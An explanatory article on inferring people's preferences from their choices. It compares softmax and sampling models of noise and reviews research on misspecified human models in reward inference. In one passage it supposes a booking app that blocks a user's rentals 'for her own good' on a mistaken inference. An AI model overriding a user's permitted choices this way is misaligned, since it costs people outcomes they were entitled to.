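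An observer who uses the softmax rule assumes that she knows what a rental is worth on average, which is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01L, and that she accepts with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(9.9 − 0.01L))).

For this to equal 0.951, β(9.9 − 0.01L) must equal ln(0.951/0.049), or about 2.97, so

L ≈ 990 − 297/β.

At β = 1, the observer concludes that L is about 693. The estimate rises with β, reaching 891 at β = 3, but it never exceeds 990, because a softmax chooser accepts more than half the time only if accepting is the better option. If β is below 0.3, the estimate is negative, which would mean that the photographer wants to lose her camera.

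More data only make the observer more confident. At β = 1, the 95% confidence interval for L narrows from about 600–785 after 100 choices to 665–722 after 1,000. Under this model, even a single acceptance is about 23,000 times as likely if L is 693 as if it is 2,000.

Now suppose the observer knows that she averages five imagined rentals. If one of the five is a loss, the total is 40 − L, so any L above 40 makes her refuse. She therefore accepts only when she imagines no losses, which happens 95.1% of the time whether L is 50, 2,000 or a million. If L were between 15 and 40, she would refuse only if she imagined at least two losses, so she would accept 99.9% of the time. The observer can infer from her occasional refusals that L is above 40, but can't narrow it down further without other information, such as the price of cameras.

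The difference matters if the observer acts on the answer. An app that handled the photographer's bookings and took L to be 693 would value each rental at 9.9 − 6.93 = £2.97 and accept every request, including the 5% she correctly declines. She would lose £10.10 per rental on average.

The app's designers couldn't detect the error without trying a different offer, because softmax reproduces the 95% exactly. If the fee fell to £5, softmax with L = 693 and β = 1 predicts that she would accept only 12% of the time, but she would still accept 95%.

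### Unaware of the loss, or indifferent to it?

The photographer's neighbour also accepts this offer 95% of the time, but her camera is old and losing it would only be as bad as losing £300. She accounts for the risk, correctly works out that a rental is worth 9.9 − 3 = £6.90 on average, and occasionally refuses because of response noise (softmax with β = 0.43 gives this rate). An observer who assumes that she pictures five rentals, and that cameras are worth about £2,000, will think she keeps forgetting about the risk. An app that blocked her rentals for her own good would cost her an average of £6.90 each time. Wrongly assuming sampling noise can therefore be as harmful as wrongly assuming softmax noise.

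Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns her reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward, so the observer can't rule out any reward without assuming something about the planner. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

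Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. Three very simple explanations fit any behaviour: the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, she wants to do exactly what she does, or she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Each takes barely more words to state than the behaviour itself. We can also reverse both the reward and the planner in any explanation and get another that is about as simple. For example, a photographer who hates losing cameras and tries to keep hers would behave just like one who loves losing them and tries to avoid what she loves.

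A realistic account of a person's biases is probably more complicated than any of these, though Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for this. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe the explanations, so the result holds only for languages they consider reasonable. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

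It is easy to accept the normative assumption that nobody wants to lose a £2,000 camera, but it doesn't settle how much a person minds the loss. Someone who pictured 35 rentals, and minded losing the camera as much as losing between £165 and £340, would accept the £10 offer 95.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the photographer. Laboratory studies have the same problem. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that to check an inferred reward, researchers would need to know the person's true reward, which they can learn only from her behaviour or her reports. Experimenters who pay participants usually assume that the participants want the money, which is reasonable but is also a normative assumption.

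### Evidence beyond repeated choices

Once we rule out the stranger explanations, the observer can learn a lot by changing the offer. The table shows how often each woman would accept.

| Offer | Photographer (five samples, L = 2,000) | Neighbour (true average, L = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| £10 fee, 1% chance of loss | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of loss raised to 5% | 77% | 9% |
| Fee cut to £2 | 95% | 39% |
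| All payoffs multiplied by ten | 95% | Almost 100% |

Changing the probability is the best way to tell them apart. Raising all the stakes together works poorly because the observer would have to wait for one of the photographer's rare refusals.

The observer could also ask each woman to say what she pictures before she decides. Her choice after mentioning a loss matters most, because the photographer would refuse while the neighbour would usually accept. But asking may change what people think about, as it may have when Spicer, Li and colleagues had people type imagined outcomes.

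The observer could misread the result of a seemingly easier test, reminding her of the risk. Suppose someone tells the photographer that the borrower might keep the camera, and she counts this as a sixth imagined rental alongside five good ones. The total is 50 − L, so she refuses if L is above 50. She would refuse even if L were 300, when she should accept, because the reminder has made a 1% risk look like one in six. From her refusal, the observer could tell that she hadn't been thinking about the loss, but not how much she minds it. It would be better to show her 100 results, 99 good and one bad. If she weighs them all, she will accept only when L is below 990, and the observer can then find L by varying the fee.

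People's behaviour while they are learning can reveal preferences that their settled behaviour doesn't. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine someone who presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana at random. If she knows that the button doesn't affect which fruit she gets, her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes. But if she is still learning, and presses the same button again after getting an apple, she probably likes apples.

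An observer has to recognise when the person being watched is learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, Giles and Chan had an observer watch a learner 181 times while assuming that the learner's behaviour was fixed. The observer ended up giving the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. An observer who knew that the learner was learning, but had one detail of the learning rule wrong, usually did much better.

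Response times are another source of evidence, and they are easy to collect. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) both use them to infer the strength of a preference. The second models a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at zero, drifts at a rate v equal to the difference in reward, and produces a choice when it reaches 1/2 or −1/2. In this model,

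probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), and
average time = tanh(v/2) / (2v).

The first formula is the softmax rule with β = 1. If v doubles from 3 to 6, the person's reliability rises only from 95% to 99.8%, which is hard to detect in a few choices, but her average decision time falls by 45%. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* considers a system that must adapt to a new kind of person from a handful of examples. It proves that the system can't always do this from choices alone, and shows that adding response times solves this problem.

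This works only if a quick decision means a strong preference. If the photographer imagines rentals until one answer is far enough ahead, she will decide fastest when she never thinks of a loss. An observer who used these formulas would infer from her speed that she strongly preferred to rent out the camera, and would underestimate L even more confidently.

### How large the errors can be

A theorem that Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 applies to the photographer. Suppose a person has some chance of taking every available action. An observer who assumes softmax is guaranteed to infer a reward that correctly identifies the best actions only if the person's most likely action is the best one in every situation. The photographer is most likely to accept, which is the worse action, so the observer has no such guarantee.

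Sometimes the observer needs to rank every possible course of action correctly, not just identify the best one. Skalse and Abate show that softmax is guaranteed to do this only when the person follows the softmax rule, though β may differ from the value the observer assumes. A model that assumes people never make mistakes has no such guarantee if the person's behavior departs from it at all.

The observer can also infer the wrong reward after even a slight mistake about how actions lead to outcomes, or about how much the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0, when it ranks everything correctly, to 1, when it ranks everything backwards. Either mistake can produce an error of 0.5 or more.

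This is possible because different rewards can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different behaviour in another. Suppose an observer learns that a rental is worth £6.90 to the neighbour on average, but doesn't know how much she values each outcome. In fact, a safe return is worth £10 to her and losing the camera is worth −£300. But with a 1% chance of loss, the average would be the same if a safe return were worth nothing and a loss were worth £690, so the observer can't tell which values are right. With a 2% chance of loss, a rental is worth £3.80 under the true values and £13.80 under the false ones, so an app that used the false ones would look for borrowers who are less honest.

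These theorems describe the worst case with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in a person's behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. They acknowledge that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and such people are probably rare.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also found that small differences between a person and a model can cause large errors, but their example changes the person's behaviour at exactly the points that the observer happens to see. They then proved that under certain conditions

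average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when choice probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. Under these conditions, a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error. Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, with simulated biases and with one estimated from real players, and found that small mismatches didn't lead to large errors.

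The main condition, which both the person and the model must meet, is roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. The photographer meets this rough version but fails the full mathematical condition, which requires c to be above zero. Her acceptance rate is the same for every L above 40, so c is zero and the formula puts no limit on the error.

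Another response is to learn the connection between behaviour and reward from data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour, which can be arbitrarily poor, together with the rewards behind them. The observer then doesn't have to choose between sampling and softmax. But someone has to supply the true rewards for the training examples, so this approach only moves the normative assumptions into the data.

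### When mistakes help the observer

Chan and colleagues found that irrational behavior can reveal more about what someone wants than perfectly rational behavior does. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including softmax noise, optimism and short-sightedness, in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. When the observer knew the kind and degree of irrationality and saw 30 actions, seven of the eight kinds could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did.

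This happens because very different rewards can make the same action best. A perfectly rational camera owner would refuse the £10 offer whether L was 1,000 or 2,000. A softmax chooser with β = 0.1 would accept about 50% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, so an observer can infer how much she minds the loss from how often she makes this mistake.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated driving, where the observer had to work out which of four rewards a driver had. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who looked only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the observer gained about half the information needed to identify the reward.

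An observer that wrongly assumed softmax often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead takes a nearby reward because she never notices a larger one further away. The softmax observer concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. Knowing the kind of irrationality was often enough, even if the observer was wrong about its degree.

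These people were all simulated, and none decided by picturing a few outcomes. Sampling noise may help the observer less, because mistakes are informative only if they depend on the reward. At a fee of £10, the photographer's mistakes are equally common for every L above 40, and they start to depend on L only at much higher fees.

### Habits and overlooked options

The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan introduced in 2022, allows mistakes to persist by applying the softmax rule to whole policies. A policy π is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and its probability is

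P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. The person draws one policy and keeps to it. Take the commuter who chose the longer route A four days in a row. In a simple version where each policy always uses the same route and route A has a 10% chance, the four days together have a probability of 10%, not 1 in 10,000. The observer expects route A again on day five and treats the whole week as one piece of evidence about what the commuter likes.

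Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Softmax predicted people's next actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens, even though it was given the goal of the game. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained on many recordings of other players, although it learned only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

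They did not test whether it also improves reward inference, but they argue that it should, since a model that can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to infer the reward when it is unknown. For someone like the photographer, the improvement would be limited. The observer would no longer treat each acceptance as separate evidence, but would still assume that better policies are more likely, so if she nearly always accepts, it would still conclude that accepting is probably good for her, though with less confidence.

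Other models assume the person considers only some of her options. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes someone who crosses a city by taxi because she is used to choosing between taxis and walking, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger one. An observer who assumes she noticed both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

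Suppose the observer initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to want good value or flashy packaging. The observer also assumes that she saw both bags, and that a shopper who sees both picks the one she prefers 95% of the time. After she buys the flashy bag once, the observer is 95% sure that she wants flashy packaging. But if there is a 50% chance that she noticed only the flashy bag, a shopper who wants good value would buy it 52.5% of the time and one who wants flashy packaging would buy it 97.5% of the time, so the observer should be only 65% sure.

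The observer rarely knows which options a person considered. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate those options. In their example, a novice uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee and can't avoid spilling most of it. If the robot assumes that she could have made any movement, it will conclude that she wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, when a person always picks the best option she has, a robot that overestimates her options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them may learn nothing but doesn't rule out the true reward.

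Jonnavittula and Losey therefore had the robot compare each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements. Most of these movements spill even more coffee, so the robot infers that the novice was trying to keep the cup upright. In simulations and a study with real users, this approach gave better results than existing methods.

Underestimating a person's options isn't always cautious, however. Freedman and colleagues simulated observers who assumed that people choose noisily. When the person had considered the best option, observers who left out some of her other options tended to be overconfident, and those who added extra ones tended to be underconfident. These errors cancelled out on average. The results were worst when the person had missed the best option and her list of options and the observer's each contained some that the other lacked. In some of these cases, her choice looked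 like the worst one available, and the observer inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

### When softmax is good enough

Softmax is simple and fast because it needs only one extra number, β, and doesn't simulate how the person thinks. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers have used it successfully to explain how people bet and which adverts they look at. A sampling model also needs assumptions about how many possibilities a person considers and how they come to mind, any of which could be wrong. In a 2025 study of simulated agents that forget what they have seen, Zhu and colleagues warn that their own model of memory is probably too simple for real people.

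For many everyday choices, an observer who assumes softmax will still identify the better option when people are sampling. The diner who pictures one evening chooses the new restaurant 60% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 1 will conclude that the new restaurant is better by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points, when the true difference is 1. The observer underestimates the difference by more than half but still recommends the right restaurant.

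Assuming the wrong kind of noise is riskiest when a rare outcome matters a lot or the best option is easy to overlook, because most of a person's choices may then be mistakes. In those cases, an observer should see what the person chooses under other odds or fees before trusting a softmax estimate, even if it fits the existing choices perfectly.
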